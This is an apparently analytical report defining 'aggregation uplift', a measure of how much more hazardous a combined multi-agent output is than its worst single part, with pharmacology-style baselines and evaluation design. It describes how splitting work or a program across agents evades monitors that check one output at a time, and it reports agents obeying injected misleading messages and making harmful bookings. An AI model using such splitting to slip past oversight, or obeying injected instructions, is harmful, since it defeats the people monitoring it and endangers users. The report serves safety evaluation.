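# Measuring how much more hazardous a combined output is than its most dangerous part

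## What is being measured

Aggregation uplift is the difference between the hazard of a finished piece of work and the hazard of its most dangerous part. The idea applies to anything made of parts, but this report is about language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to take actions, such as searching a database or writing code, to carry out a task. Several agents can share a job, with one splitting it up, others each doing a portion, and another combining the results. Safety checks tend to cover only one agent or one output at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warned that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and that combining systems that are harmless on their own can produce new capabilities.

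*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which three agents hold different parts of a company's records. One holds the name for each customer number, another holds the purchases for each number, and the third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three learns that a customer called John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit and has no diagnosed heart condition. The obvious inference is that John is worried about his heart and is checking it himself. No agent held that information, and each answer looked harmless when the agent gave it.

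This can happen without an attacker. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes a system in which agent A retrieves data from one dataset, agent B retrieves data from another, and agent C writes up both for a user. Even if A and B each had permission for what they retrieved, the write-up may reveal something that neither dataset reveals alone. Tallam calls this "aggregation inference" and traces it to older work on statistical databases and on classified information, where it is known as the mosaic effect. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, uses "inference" for a secret that an adversary can deduce from one response and "composition" for a secret that comes out only from two or more. Controls that inspect each step separately are least effective against composition.

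### The parts, the whole and the hazard score

A *contribution*, or part, is an output that one agent or one step produces separately. The *composed artifact*, or whole, is the finished thing made from the contributions. The *assembler* is the person or model that puts them together. The assembler is agent C in Tallam's arrangement and whoever asked the three questions in John's case.

The *hazard score* h(S) is the measured hazard when a stated user holds the set S of contributions and nothing else beyond ordinary resources, meaning whatever that user would have anyway, such as a search engine. It is often convenient to make h a probability, for instance the probability that the user completes some harmful task. Aggregation uplift is then

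aggregation uplift = h(whole) − the largest h(single part).

The measure subtracts the best-part baseline, which is the hazard of the most dangerous part. Other baselines are possible and would measure different things. If the user is also the assembler, having the whole means having all the contributions and still needing to join them. If an agent joins them, the user receives a finished product, and h(whole), the hazard of the combined output, also includes the effect of the agent's skill.

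The combined output has to be scored directly, because its hazard cannot be calculated from the scores of its parts alone. Suppose a door has a four-digit code, a burglar gets one attempt, and there are two notes with two digits on each. If one note has the first two digits and the other has the last two, either note alone leaves 100 possible codes, so each part has a hazard score of 0.01. The two together reveal the full code, so h(whole) is 1 and the aggregation uplift is 0.99. If both notes instead have the first two digits, each still scores 0.01, but so does the pair, and the uplift is zero.

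The same lock shows how much h depends on the user and the circumstances. If the burglar gets ten attempts, either of the two notes that complete each other gives a 10% chance of getting in, and the uplift falls to 0.9. With a hundred attempts, either note is sufficient and the uplift is zero. A burglar who already knows the last two digits needs only the first note, and a device that enters codes automatically has much the same effect as extra time. A hazard score therefore means little without a description of the user, their tools and the time allowed, and these must be the same for the parts as for the whole. Otherwise, the uplift also includes the effect of, say, giving the whole to a more skilled user.

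Patil and colleagues build this dependence into their definition by writing the secret as a function of the adversary's state, which includes the answers collected so far and whatever the adversary knew at the start. They also give their attacking model a correct plan of which steps to take, to get close to an upper limit on leakage. With this plan, the attacker recovered the secret in up to 70% of cases when the defending agents relied on ordinary step-by-step reasoning. An attacker who had to work out which agents to question would presumably do worse, and so have a lower hazard score h from the same three agents.

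### The yes-or-no version

Much of the existing work tests only whether harmless parts can make a harmful whole. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) state this condition most clearly in *SEAM*, a benchmark for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. In one of its tasks, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session's page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. The client record, on a different page, shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. The request is legitimate and neither page contains a warning, but the booking puts her at risk.

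Write I for the instruction and o₁, …, oₙ for the things the agent observes on the way. Zhou and colleagues require that

harm(I) = false; harm(oᵢ) = false for every i; and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

Here harm(·) is a careful human reader's judgement of whether carrying out the action would harm the person it is for. The first clause matters as much as the second because, without it, the request itself could be the source of the hazard and the observations would be irrelevant. The benchmark tests one agent reading several screens, but the condition also applies to multi-agent systems if each screen is treated as a contribution and the agent as the assembler.

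They also checked that the condition held in practice. Each task has a harmless twin in which one fact is different (the tub is at 32 °C, for example), and they asked a model whether it was safe to proceed. When the model saw all the pages, it distinguished the harmful version from the twin well, with a discrimination of 0.88 to 0.92. When it saw only the page about the person or only the page about the object, its average discrimination was 0.00. Human annotators who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 from the harmful versions and 3 of 144 from the harmless ones.

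But a yes-or-no condition discards the size of the gap. Suppose that "harmful" means a hazard score above 0.5. Parts at 0.49 and a whole at 0.51 satisfy the condition, and so do parts at 0.01 and a whole at 0.99. Parts at 0.6 and a whole at 1 fail it because the parts are already harmful, even though the uplift is 0.4. The benchmark's headline results measure how often an agent notices the danger and stops, not how much more dangerous the combined pages are than the worst single page. The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings, and in only 1.1% to 22.0% when the user stated the danger in a sentence.

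### Proofs that safety does not carry over

Several authors have proved that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) contains the shortest proof. Spera represents a system as a set of capabilities together with rules of the form "whoever has all of these also gets that". A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly, until nothing new appears, never produces a forbidden capability. Suppose there are three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ is safe because the rule never applies, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can reach f. The example depends on the rule requiring both capabilities. If every rule had only one precondition, one of the agents could already reach anything that the pair could reach.

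Spera concedes that the counterexample is not mathematically new, and that security researchers have studied the combining of capabilities for decades. A provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so there is also a commercial interest. The paper's empirical result is perhaps more informative. In a sample of recorded multi-tool tasks, 42.6% contained at least one "and" dependency. Such dependencies are therefore common, but most presumably lead to harmless outcomes such as a hotel booking, and the figure does not measure how many lead to harm.

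Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a stronger conclusion with two families of very simple agents. For each number k, sender k sends k and stops, while receiver k runs a dangerous program if it receives k and otherwise stops. Every agent is safe alone, and a sender paired with a receiver is dangerous exactly when their numbers match. No list of approved agents can therefore ensure that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list, but sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together.

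Franco and Gershenson also show that a dangerous program can run in pieces. For any program q, there are two other programs, neither equivalent to q, that do exactly what q does when one runs on the output of the other. If two agents each run one of these programs and each agent has its own monitor, neither monitor would flag anything, even if it could recognise q perfectly, because each checks only one of the two programs. Franco and Gershenson prove that such perfect recognition is impossible in general.

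*Runaway Reaction* (2026) contains a related theorem about "skills", which are bundles of capabilities. If a combination of skills is safe, then each skill in it is safe, but two safe skills can combine into something unsafe. When they do, the unsafe element must be among the capability arrangements that only the combination creates, so vetting the skills one at a time misses it.

The one-way relation has a counterpart for hazard scores. A user who can ignore whatever is useless should do at least as well with the whole as with any part of it, so the aggregation uplift should not be negative. With real people and models, the uplift may sometimes be negative because extra material can confuse them and measurements are noisy. Beyond that, the theorems establish that a gap can exist but don't give its size.

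### Measures of the gap, and some that resemble it

Three kinds of measure can quantify the hazard of a piece of material. Uplift to a person is how much better people perform a hazardous task when they have the material, and researchers measure it with human trials. Task-completion gain is the increase in the share of tasks that a fixed solver, usually a language model, completes when it has the material. Information measures express how far the material narrows down a fact that was meant to stay hidden.

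All three can also be used for a different comparison, between having the material and not having it. *Counterfactual uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with the material than the same kind of person does without it. In the door example, a burglar with no notes and one attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in, so the counterfactual uplift of the two complementary notes is 0.9999, and their aggregation uplift is 0.99. The two figures are close only because each note is so weak alone. If one note had all four digits and the other had a shopping list, the counterfactual uplift of the pair would still be 0.9999, but the aggregation uplift would be zero. A trial that gives one group the finished artifact and the other group nothing would have the same expected result in both cases.

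Aggregation uplift is the difference between two counterfactual uplifts. If h(∅) is the score of a user who has no contributions, the counterfactual uplift of the whole is h(whole) − h(∅), and that of the best part is h(best part) − h(∅). Subtracting the second from the first cancels h(∅) and leaves the aggregation uplift. So two counterfactual trials, one with the whole and one with the most dangerous part, are enough in principle, provided that the users and conditions match.

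"Harm amplification" could be confused with aggregation uplift because of its name, but it measures how a deliberate fault spreads. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a finance system of seven specialist agents. Rahman and colleagues run the system once normally and once with a disturbance in some agent or shared channel, such as a swapped account number. They then divide the deviation across the whole run by the deviation in the part they disturbed. Aggregation uplift is a difference rather than a ratio, and it can be large even when every agent has done what it was supposed to do. Rahman and colleagues also note that the most amplified attack may not be the most harmful one, so a large ratio need not mean much harm.

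### A running example

Real cases are messy, so this example uses exact quantities. Suppose somebody wants to identify one person among 64, all equally likely at the outset. Each person has three attributes, say a building, a shift and a job grade, and each attribute has four possible values. Exactly one person has each of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The four values of each attribute are therefore equally common, and the attributes are independent, so knowing a person's building doesn't help you predict their shift.

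Three agents each reveal one attribute of the same person. Any single answer leaves 16 candidates, any two leave 4, and all three leave 1. Each answer is a contribution, and the three together are the whole. The user is also the assembler and has a staff list with everyone's attributes, which counts as an ordinary resource. The user reads the list without mistakes and has time for one guess. The hazard score is the chance that the guess is correct.

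Patil and colleagues score their scenarios in a similar way, counting an attempt as a leak if the adversary's final answer matches the secret. Their attacker is a language model, which can fail because it never obtained a fragment or because it obtained them all but combined them wrongly, so they separately record whether it retrieved every intermediate value correctly. Neither failure can occur in the example with 64 people. The agents always answer truthfully, the three answers are equally useful, and none repeats anything in the others.

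## Choosing what to compare the whole with

In the example with 64 people, a user who has all three answers always names the right person, so h(whole) is 1. The size of the gap then depends on what one subtracts from 1. Pharmacologists and toxicologists face the same choice when they test drug combinations and chemical mixtures, and have argued about it for a century. They call the comparison a *null model*, a rule that predicts a combination's effect by assuming that its components do not influence one another. An effect above the prediction is called synergy, and an effect below it is called antagonism. In both cases, the difference between the actual and predicted effects is called interaction.

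### No material and the best part

One option is to compare the whole with no material. A user with only the staff list has a 1 in 64 chance (0.016), so the counterfactual uplift of the three answers together is 0.984. This is the right figure for deciding whether anyone should have the finished artifact, but, as with the door code, it doesn't measure the hazard of the parts.

The best-part baseline, max h({i}), is 0.0625 because each answer alone gives a 1 in 16 chance, so the aggregation uplift is 0.9375. Pharmacologists call this baseline the "highest single agent" and often credit it to J. H. Gaddum. It suits a system whose safety checks inspect one output at a time. Such checks can detect at most the hazard of the most dangerous single output, so the uplift is the additional hazard they cannot detect.

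A positive uplift doesn't show that the parts help each other. Suppose two documents describe different ways into a building, and each way works 10% of the time. A burglar with both documents can try both ways, and so succeeds more often than with either document alone, even though neither document makes the other more useful.

### Adding up the separate effects

Adding the separate scores is a simple way to allow for this, but the sum can exceed 100% when there are many parts. In the example with 64 people, the sum is 3/16, or 0.1875, but ten parts that each give a 15% chance would add up to 150%. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* (Sinzger, Vanhoefer and colleagues, 2019) raises the same objection for drugs, where the sum will in general exceed the largest effect that can occur. Adding raw scores also counts the user's unaided chance once for every part. In the example,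 that chance is 1/64 and each of the three answers adds 3/64, so counting it only once gives 10/64, or 0.156.

*Bliss independence*, named after Chester Bliss, treats the separate effects as independent events. If part i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the whole fails only when every part fails, so the predicted score is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For the two ways into the building, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19. For the three answers, it gives 1 − (15/16)³, or about 0.176, and the whole exceeds that by about 0.824. The 0.176 is the chance that at least one of three people is right if each holds one answer, guesses once and doesn't talk to the others. This comparison favors the separate parts because it allows three guesses in total, while the user with all the answers has only one.

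The best part, the Bliss value and the sum correspond to different assumptions about how much the parts' successes overlap. If the whole succeeds in exactly the cases where at least one part would have succeeded alone, its score depends on that overlap. It equals the best part's score if the weaker parts succeed only where the strongest one does, the Bliss value if the parts' successes coincide as often as expected by chance, and the sum if no two parts succeed in the same case. A whole that scores more than the sum must have succeeded in some cases where every part would have failed. In the example with 64 people, these make up at least 1 − 0.1875, or about 81%, of all cases.

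With two parts, the choice between Bliss and the best part as the baseline matters most when the parts are moderately strong. If each part scores p, the Bliss value exceeds the best part's score by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Wooten, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics*, regard this as a bias against moderately effective drugs, because their combinations must outperform the best single drug by more to count as synergistic. In a large screen of cancer drugs, they found that Bliss tended to classify such combinations as antagonistic.

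### Loewe's rule and the sham combination

The main argument against using either Bliss or the best part as the standard is a thought experiment called the sham combination. Suppose that one milligram of a drug produces 10% of its maximum effect, two milligrams produce 40%, and two bottles labeled A and B each contain one milligram. A patient who takes both gets the 40% effect. Either bottle alone gives 10%, and the Bliss value is 19%, so both standards absurdly imply that the drug is synergistic with itself.

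Siegfried Loewe's rule, *dose addition*, avoids this by adding doses instead of effects. Let dᵢ be the dose of drug i in the mixture, and let Dᵢ(x) be the dose of drug i that would produce the effect x on its own. The predicted effect is the x that solves

d₁/D₁(x) + d₂/D₂(x) + … + dₙ/Dₙ(x) = 1.

Two milligrams produce a 40% effect, and each of the two bottles contains half that dose. The fractions add up to 1, so the rule predicts a 40% effect and there is no synergy. The rule also works for different drugs. Sinzger and colleagues give the example of combining a third of the dose of drug A that produces half its maximum effect with two thirds of the corresponding dose of drug B. If the two drugs have the same maximum effect, the rule predicts that the combination will produce half of it.

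Loewe's rule also has problems. Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes (2018), in *Additive Dose Response Models*, trace it to the premises that a drug does not interact with itself and that doses with equal effects are interchangeable. They prove that converting drug A into B gives the same result as converting B into A only if equivalent doses are always proportional. If one milligram of A matches three of B, then ten of A must match thirty of B. This condition mostly failed in two datasets of drug pairs that supposedly do not interact. Loewe's equation also has no solution for effects that one of the drugs cannot reach at any dose. Wooten and colleagues reject the sham combination as a test of validity, because rules that pass it overstate synergy for drugs whose effect rises only slowly with the dose.

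Pharmacologists have not agreed on what to compare the effect of a drug combination with. According to Wooten and colleagues, a committee met in Saariselkä, Finland, in 1992 to reconcile the rules of Bliss and Loewe. It failed, and recommended only that researchers state how they had calculated synergy.

Text has no natural dose, but in the example with 64 people we can count attributes instead. A single agent that reveals one attribute gives the user a 1/16 chance of identifying the person, two attributes give a 1/4 chance, and three give certainty. Certainty takes three attributes and each of the three agents supplies one, so the fractions are 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. Loewe's rule therefore predicts a score of 1, and the interaction is zero, because three agents with one attribute each are as hazardous as one agent with three. This calculation assumes that the attributes are equally useful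 and don't overlap, but the information in real documents rarely divides into units like that.

| Baseline | Formula | Value with 64 people | Whole minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No material | h(∅) | 0.016 | 0.984 |
| Best part | max h({i}) | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |
| Bliss independence | 1 − ∏(1 − h({i})) | 0.176 | 0.824 |
| Sum of the parts | Σ h({i}) | 0.1875 | 0.8125 |
| Loewe dose addition | the x for which Σ dᵢ/Dᵢ(x) = 1 | 1 | 0 |

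Text also differs from drugs because a second copy adds nothing. A user who hears twice which building the person works in still has 16 candidates. The best-part baseline is better for exact copies because it correctly gives 0.0625 for the two identical answers, while Bliss gives 0.121 and would class the pair as antagonistic. The two bottles are more like two halves of one document, a case where the best-part baseline is much weaker, as the last part of this section explains.

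### How the scale changes the answer

Each answer in the example quadruples the user's chance, raising it from 1/64 to 1/16, then to 1/4, and then to 1. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the user starts at −6 and each answer adds 2, so all three bring the total to 0. The effects add up exactly, so there is no interaction on this scale. On the ordinary probability scale, the chance with all three answers exceeds the sum of the chances with each answer alone by 0.81.

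Statisticians often use a third scale for success rates, the logarithm of the odds. A chance of 1/64 is odds of 1 to 63 and a chance of 1/16 is odds of 1 to 15, so one answer multiplies the odds by 4.2. Multiplying by 4.2 three times gives predicted odds of about 1.18 to 1, or a 54% chance. The user succeeds every time, so there is an interaction on this scale too, though the prediction is much closer than the plain sum. The agents and their answers are the same in all three calculations, so a claim that parts "interact" is incomplete without the scale.

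The aggregation uplift has the same sign on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, but its size depends on the scale, and so does the ranking of different cases. Suppose one combination raises a user's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.11 and another raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. The first is an elevenfold increase and the second is less than twofold, so the first looks worse on a logarithmic scale. But if 100 people make the attempt, the first produces 10 extra successes and the second produces 40. When each success does about the same harm, it makes sense to use the probability scale, as the definition of aggregation uplift does.

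### Large uplift without synergy

The best-known demonstration that harmless doses can add up comes from toxicology. In *Something from "Nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate estrogen on yeast cells that respond to the hormone. They mixed the chemicals in amounts adjusted for potency so that none would dominate. Each was at half its no-observed-effect concentration, the highest tested concentration at which the effect is statistically indistinguishable from none. Together they produced up to 40% of the maximum effect.

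Loewe's rule, which toxicologists call concentration addition, predicted the result very well, while the sum of the separate effects and the Bliss value were both clearly too low. So the mixture had a large uplift over its best part but no synergy under concentration addition. In *Endocrine Disruption*, a talk on the same work, Kortenkamp points out that anyone who had used either of the other two rules would have wrongly reported synergy. He prefers concentration addition because all eight chemicals activate the same receptor. Anyone claiming synergy between agents' outputs would need a comparable reason for their choice of null model, and far less is known about how outputs combine than about hormone receptors.

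Similar effects occur in live animals. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish* reports that a mixture of estrogenic chemicals, each at a concentration that had no effect alone, produced an effect of more than 50%. The paper also concludes that if effects are additive in Loewe's sense, the mixture always exceeds its strongest component. Additive parts should therefore produce a positive uplift over the strongest component, and only a negative or zero uplift would be surprising.

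Even Bliss independence, whose prediction for the yeast was too low, allows large uplifts when there are many parts. Kortenkamp calculates that 100 chemicals that each produce 1% of the maximum effect would together produce 63%. The uplift over the best part is 0.62, and the interaction is zero because the calculation assumes independence. With 0.1% each, the total is still 9.5%. The same arithmetic would apply to 100 language model outputs that each offered an independent 1% chance of success, and a filter that flags anything above 5% would pass all of them.

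A part that tests as harmless may still have an effect. Kortenkamp's group estimated from a fitted curve that o,p'-DDT, a pesticide ingredient, produced 9% of the maximum effect at its no-observed-effect concentration, but the test was too noisy to detect it. An evaluation that finds no hazard in any single output may have the same problem, and small errors in the scores of many parts can considerably change a Bliss value or a sum.

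### When the whole is less than the sum

Effects can also overlap so much that adding them up greatly overstates the total. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on everyday tasks in a simulated environment with nine apps. They ran each task once without obstacles, then with up to four obstacles one at a time, and then with all of them at once. The obstacles were a message from someone other than the user asking for a change to the task, an unrelated instruction in a record, a request to change data in an app that the task did not cover, and an error message that left it unclear whether an action had gone through.

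Lia and Dipta call these obstacles hazards, but they measured how many tasks the agents failed, so a hazard's "score" here is the drop in pass rate it caused. The average pass rate was 69.5% without hazards and 31.3% with all four. The drops from each hazard alone add up to 67.3 percentage points, while all four together lowered the pass rate by 38.2. For every model, the pass rate with all four was higher than it would have been if the losses were independent, probably because the hazards often ruined the same tasks and each failed task counts only once.

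Against the best-part baseline, the combination was only about 6 points worse than the most damaging hazard alone. (The figure is approximate because not every hazard could be added to every task.) That hazard, on average, was the misleading message from someone else, which caused a 31.8-point drop on its own. Four models did better with all four hazards than with the worst one alone, so their uplift was negative. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, passed 45.6% of tasks when it faced only the misleading message and 56.0% when it faced all four hazards. Seeing several odd messages may have made the agents more suspicious, or they may sometimes have stopped before reaching the misleading message. Agents obeyed that message in 43.1% of runs when it was the only hazard and in 36.5% when the others were present, which fits either explanation.

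Of the failures that Lia and Dipta recorded with all the hazards present, 18.9% did not occur in any of the matching single-hazard runs. They treat this as an upper bound because they could not always observe what had happened. A total below the sum can therefore still include some real interaction, hidden by the much larger overlap. Finding it requires looking at individual tasks or smaller combinations of hazards.

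Research on teams of people and AI systems shows how the baseline can change the conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

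The loss comes from cases where the AI was the stronger member. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the same meta-analysis found a g of 0.46 when the person was better alone and −0.54 when the AI was. A person who can't tell when the AI is right will sometimes overrule a correct answer. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update with more recent studies, found a somewhat larger average loss against the better member, −0.35, across 171 comparisons. The studies varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. A reanalysis of the original studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, tentatively found better results where participants learned whether their decisions had been correct.

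The meta-analysis compares teams with their better member, so it covers only tasks that the person and the AI can each do alone. On those tasks, the team's problem is mostly deciding whom to trust. In the example with 64 people, no agent has the full answer, so there is no strong member to overrule. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that combined outputs are usually less hazardous than their best part. It is more relevant to an assembler who receives several complete but conflicting plans and has to choose between them. Such an assembler could easily do worse than someone who received only the best plan.

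### What a single copy could have produced

Comparing the whole with the parts that agents actually produced does not show whether one agent could have produced the whole alone. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies this question for a designer who gives different prompts to copies of the same model and merges the results. The baseline is everything that a single copy could produce with any prompt and any amount of computation. Aggregation adds something only if the copies can produce each part and no single copy can produce the merged output.

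In Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan's model, an output is a list of amounts, one for each characteristic, such as the share of a reading list that covers a certain topic. The designer faces two limits: the AI model cannot produce every combination of amounts, and a prompt can only reward broad features that lump several characteristics together. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan identify three ways in which merging can get around these limits, and illustrate each with outputs of the form (x₁, x₂, x₃).

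- *Feasibility expansion* means that the merged output is one that the model cannot produce. Suppose that x₃ is useful content, x₁ and x₂ are two kinds of error, and the model never produces more useful content than errors, so x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂. One copy produces (1, 0, 1) and another produces (0, 1, 1). Keeping only what they have in common leaves (0, 0, 1), which is useful content without errors.
- *Support expansion* means that the merged output has a characteristic that a given part lacks. Suppose that the designer wants x₁ and x₂ in equal amounts. A unit of x₁ adds 1 to one feature, a unit of x₂ adds 1 to the other, and a unit of x₃ adds 0.6 to both. A copy that has one unit to spend and a prompt to raise both features will choose x₃, because splitting the unit between x₁ and x₂ adds only 0.5 to each. The designer can instead ask one copy for x₁ and another for x₂, and average them to get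 (½, ½, 0).
- *Binding set contraction* means that a part was up against one of the model's limits and the merged output is not. Suppose that x₃ now adds only 0.2 to each feature, but the model must produce at least as much x₃ as x₁ and x₂ together. A single copy will produce no more x₃ than it has to, so no prompt gets x₃ alone. Two copies can produce (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which again have (0, 0, 1) in common.

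They prove that at least one of these mechanisms is necessary for aggregation to add something. The merged output must either be infeasible for a single copy (feasibility expansion), or show support expansion or binding set contraction relative to every part. Feasibility expansion is also sufficient for aggregation to add something under some prompting limitation. The other two mechanisms are not sufficient, but stricter versions of them, together with feasibility expansion, give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

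The theorem concerns which outputs a designer can obtain, not how hazardous they are, and Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan's experiments with real language models cover only a toy task of generating lists of references. The baseline is still useful. If one agent had access to all three attributes in the example with 64 people and would reveal them on request, splitting the questions among three agents would give the user nothing new, despite an aggregation uplift of 0.9375. If that agent would refuse the full request but the three separate agents would each answer, the user could get all three attributes only by splitting the questions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a multi-agent system is more dangerous than a single agent therefore needs to test the single agent on the whole task.

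### Cutting the work into smaller pieces

The most serious objection to the best-part baseline is that it depends on how one divides the work. Cutting the same artifact into smaller pieces makes the most dangerous piece weaker and the uplift larger, even though the artifact is just as dangerous. In the example with 64 people, each attribute has four possible values, so one can split it into two yes-or-no answers, each of which halves the number of candidates instead of cutting it to a quarter.

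| Division of the same information | Score of the best part | Aggregation uplift |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with all three attributes | 1 | 0 |
| One answer with two attributes, another with one | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Three answers with one attribute each | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |
| Six yes-or-no answers | 0.031 | 0.969 |

If extra material never makes the user worse off, cutting a report into smaller pieces can only raise the aggregation uplift or leave it unchanged. Each smaller piece is contained in a larger one and cannot score higher than it, so further cutting never raises the best part's score. The aggregation uplift can never exceed the counterfactual uplift, which is 0.984 here, because no piece scores lower than having no material. If someone cuts a report into single letters, the two uplifts are practically the same, and the aggregation uplift gives no further information about how the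 agents worked.

The objection is another form of the sham combination, since dividing one document into two is like dividing one bottle into two. Switching to Bliss doesn't solve the problem. The Bliss value is 1 for the single answer, 0.297 for the division into two, 0.176 for three and 0.173 for six. It changes little between three and six pieces, but a developer could still eliminate the gap by having one agent deliver everything. Loewe's rule would give a gap of zero for every division in the table, if a suitable unit of dose exists, but it would therefore also hide the difference between one agent that reveals everything and three agents whose answers each pass inspection.

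One reply is to fix the unit as one agent's output, or as whatever the safety check actually inspects. The measure's dependence on how the output is divided then becomes a reason to use it, because a monitor that reads pieces one by one sees less of the danger when the pieces are smaller. Franco and Gershenson's dangerous program that runs as two separate programs is an extreme case. This reply is convincing for a single system with a known monitor, but less so for comparing systems, because the number of agents is a design choice. A job divided among fifty agents will tend to have a higher uplift than the same job divided among five, even if the results are equally dangerous and nobody checks either.

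Evaluators can also report the uplift for several divisions, such as by message, by agent and by group of agents, along with h(whole) and h(∅). Suppose h(whole) is 0.9, h(∅) is close to zero, and the uplift is 0.85 when the pieces are single messages but 0.05 when they are each agent's full output. Then at least one agent produced something nearly as dangerous as the finished artifact, and a monitor reading all of that agent's output could have caught it. If the uplift is still 0.85 for the agents' full outputs, only a check on several agents together would have been enough. The evaluators should choose the divisions before they score anything, so that they can't pick the one that gives the number they want.

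## Testing the parts, the subsets and the whole

Once evaluators have decided what counts as a part, they need hazard scores for the parts and for the whole. The method that needs the fewest resources is to measure task-completion gain. The same automated solver attempts the same tasks several times with different material. If it completes 5% of the tasks with no material and 12% with a certain document, the document's gain is 7 percentage points. The aggregation uplift is the gain from the whole minus the largest gain from any single part.

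### Changing only the material

Each task needs an end state that a program can check. In the benchmark with the spa booking, Zhou and colleagues run the booking site themselves and count a run as harmful only if the site's log contains a matching confirmation, such as one for the 40 °C session with Mei Lin among the guests. The agent's text is a poor substitute for the log, because in about 98% of the harmful runs by one DeepSeek model, the agent made the booking without telling the user about the danger. Zhou and colleagues also test the scorer by running a program that follows the request literally in every task. The scorer has to mark the result as harmful in the harmful version and as completed in the harmless twin.

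The solver has to stay the same, including its version and settings. Two builds of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both at high reasoning effort, took the harmful action in 51.9% and 17.5% of runs on the same tasks. The starting conditions matter too. Rahman and colleagues begin both runs of each pair from the same database seed.

A fixed budget can still give misleading results if it is too small for the solver. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but it used all 40 of its steps in 93% of them, although the shortest route takes 10 to 12. It also finished only 24.2% of the harmless twins, so its low score mostly reflects unfinished work. Harmless tasks with the same structure help detect this problem. Patil and colleagues also include harmless questions that a solver can answer only by combining several agents' replies.

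The solver should also receive the material in the same way each time. Zhou and colleagues put one sentence about the danger either in the user's instruction or in an email that the agent reads on screen. Without extended reasoning, the earlier DeepSeek build took the harmful action in 7.6% of runs when the sentence was in the instruction and 58.3% when it was in the email. If a solver has to open the parts as files but finds the finished artifact in its prompt, some of the apparent uplift may come from where the material was placed.

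*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides software for changing such choices one at a time. The software extends Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, and divides a multi-agent experiment into six separately adjustable layers, including the agents, the task, the attack and the defense. In one comparison, two defenses that check agents' actions one by one cut a single compromised agent's success by 60 points on a coding task, but gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded.

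However, ORBIT's standard success score is less suited to measuring aggregation uplift. It counts an attack as successful if a judge decides that at least one agent carried out a harmful action, so it could miss harm that results entirely from actions that look harmless. Measuring the uplift requires scoring the end state that the agents produce together.

### Four conditions

The basic test has four conditions. The scores below are for the 64-person example, but with a solver that makes mistakes. It can use one answer correctly, but when it has to match all three answers with the staff list, it gets the wrong person 40% of the time.

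| Condition | What the solver has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | Staff list | 0.016 |
| Best part | Staff list and one answer | 0.0625 |
| All parts, unassembled | Staff list and three separate answers | 0.6 |
| Composed artifact | Staff list and a report that names the person | 1 |

The aggregation uplift is the difference between the last score and the best part's, or 0.9375. The condition with unassembled parts splits it in two:

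aggregation uplift = [h(all parts, unassembled) − h(best part)] + [h(composed artifact) − h(all parts, unassembled)].

The first bracket is what the extra content adds (0.5375 here), and the second is what assembly adds (0.4 here). If the user is also the assembler, there is no separate artifact and the second bracket disappears.

The split depends on the solver. A solver that never made mistakes would score 1 with the three separate answers, so the content would account for the whole uplift. A safety check that blocks only the finished report would achieve little against such a solver, but it could prevent many of a weaker solver's successes. The second bracket can also be negative, for example if a careless assembler leaves out an important detail.

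Evaluators usually can't tell in advance which part is the most dangerous, so they have to test every part separately. The wording of the question also affects the result. Zhou and colleagues' original test of single pages let the model answer "unclear" and told it not to object merely because information was missing. When they removed that option and that instruction, the page about the object alone separated harmful versions from harmless ones with a discrimination of 0.11 to 0.26, up from about zero. The models now objected more often to things that are dangerous to some people, such as a gift with a button battery, even though the page didn't identify the recipient. The full set of pages still separated the versions much better, with a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.98.

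### An assembler that could have done it alone

A composed artifact may be dangerous because of what the assembler already knew. To check, evaluators can give the assembler the same request and tools but none of the contributions, and pass whatever it writes to the solver. Suppose the highest-scoring part scores 0.05, the artifact made from all the parts scores 0.95, and the one made without them scores 0.9. The aggregation uplift is 0.9, but the contributions raised the assembler's score by only 0.05.

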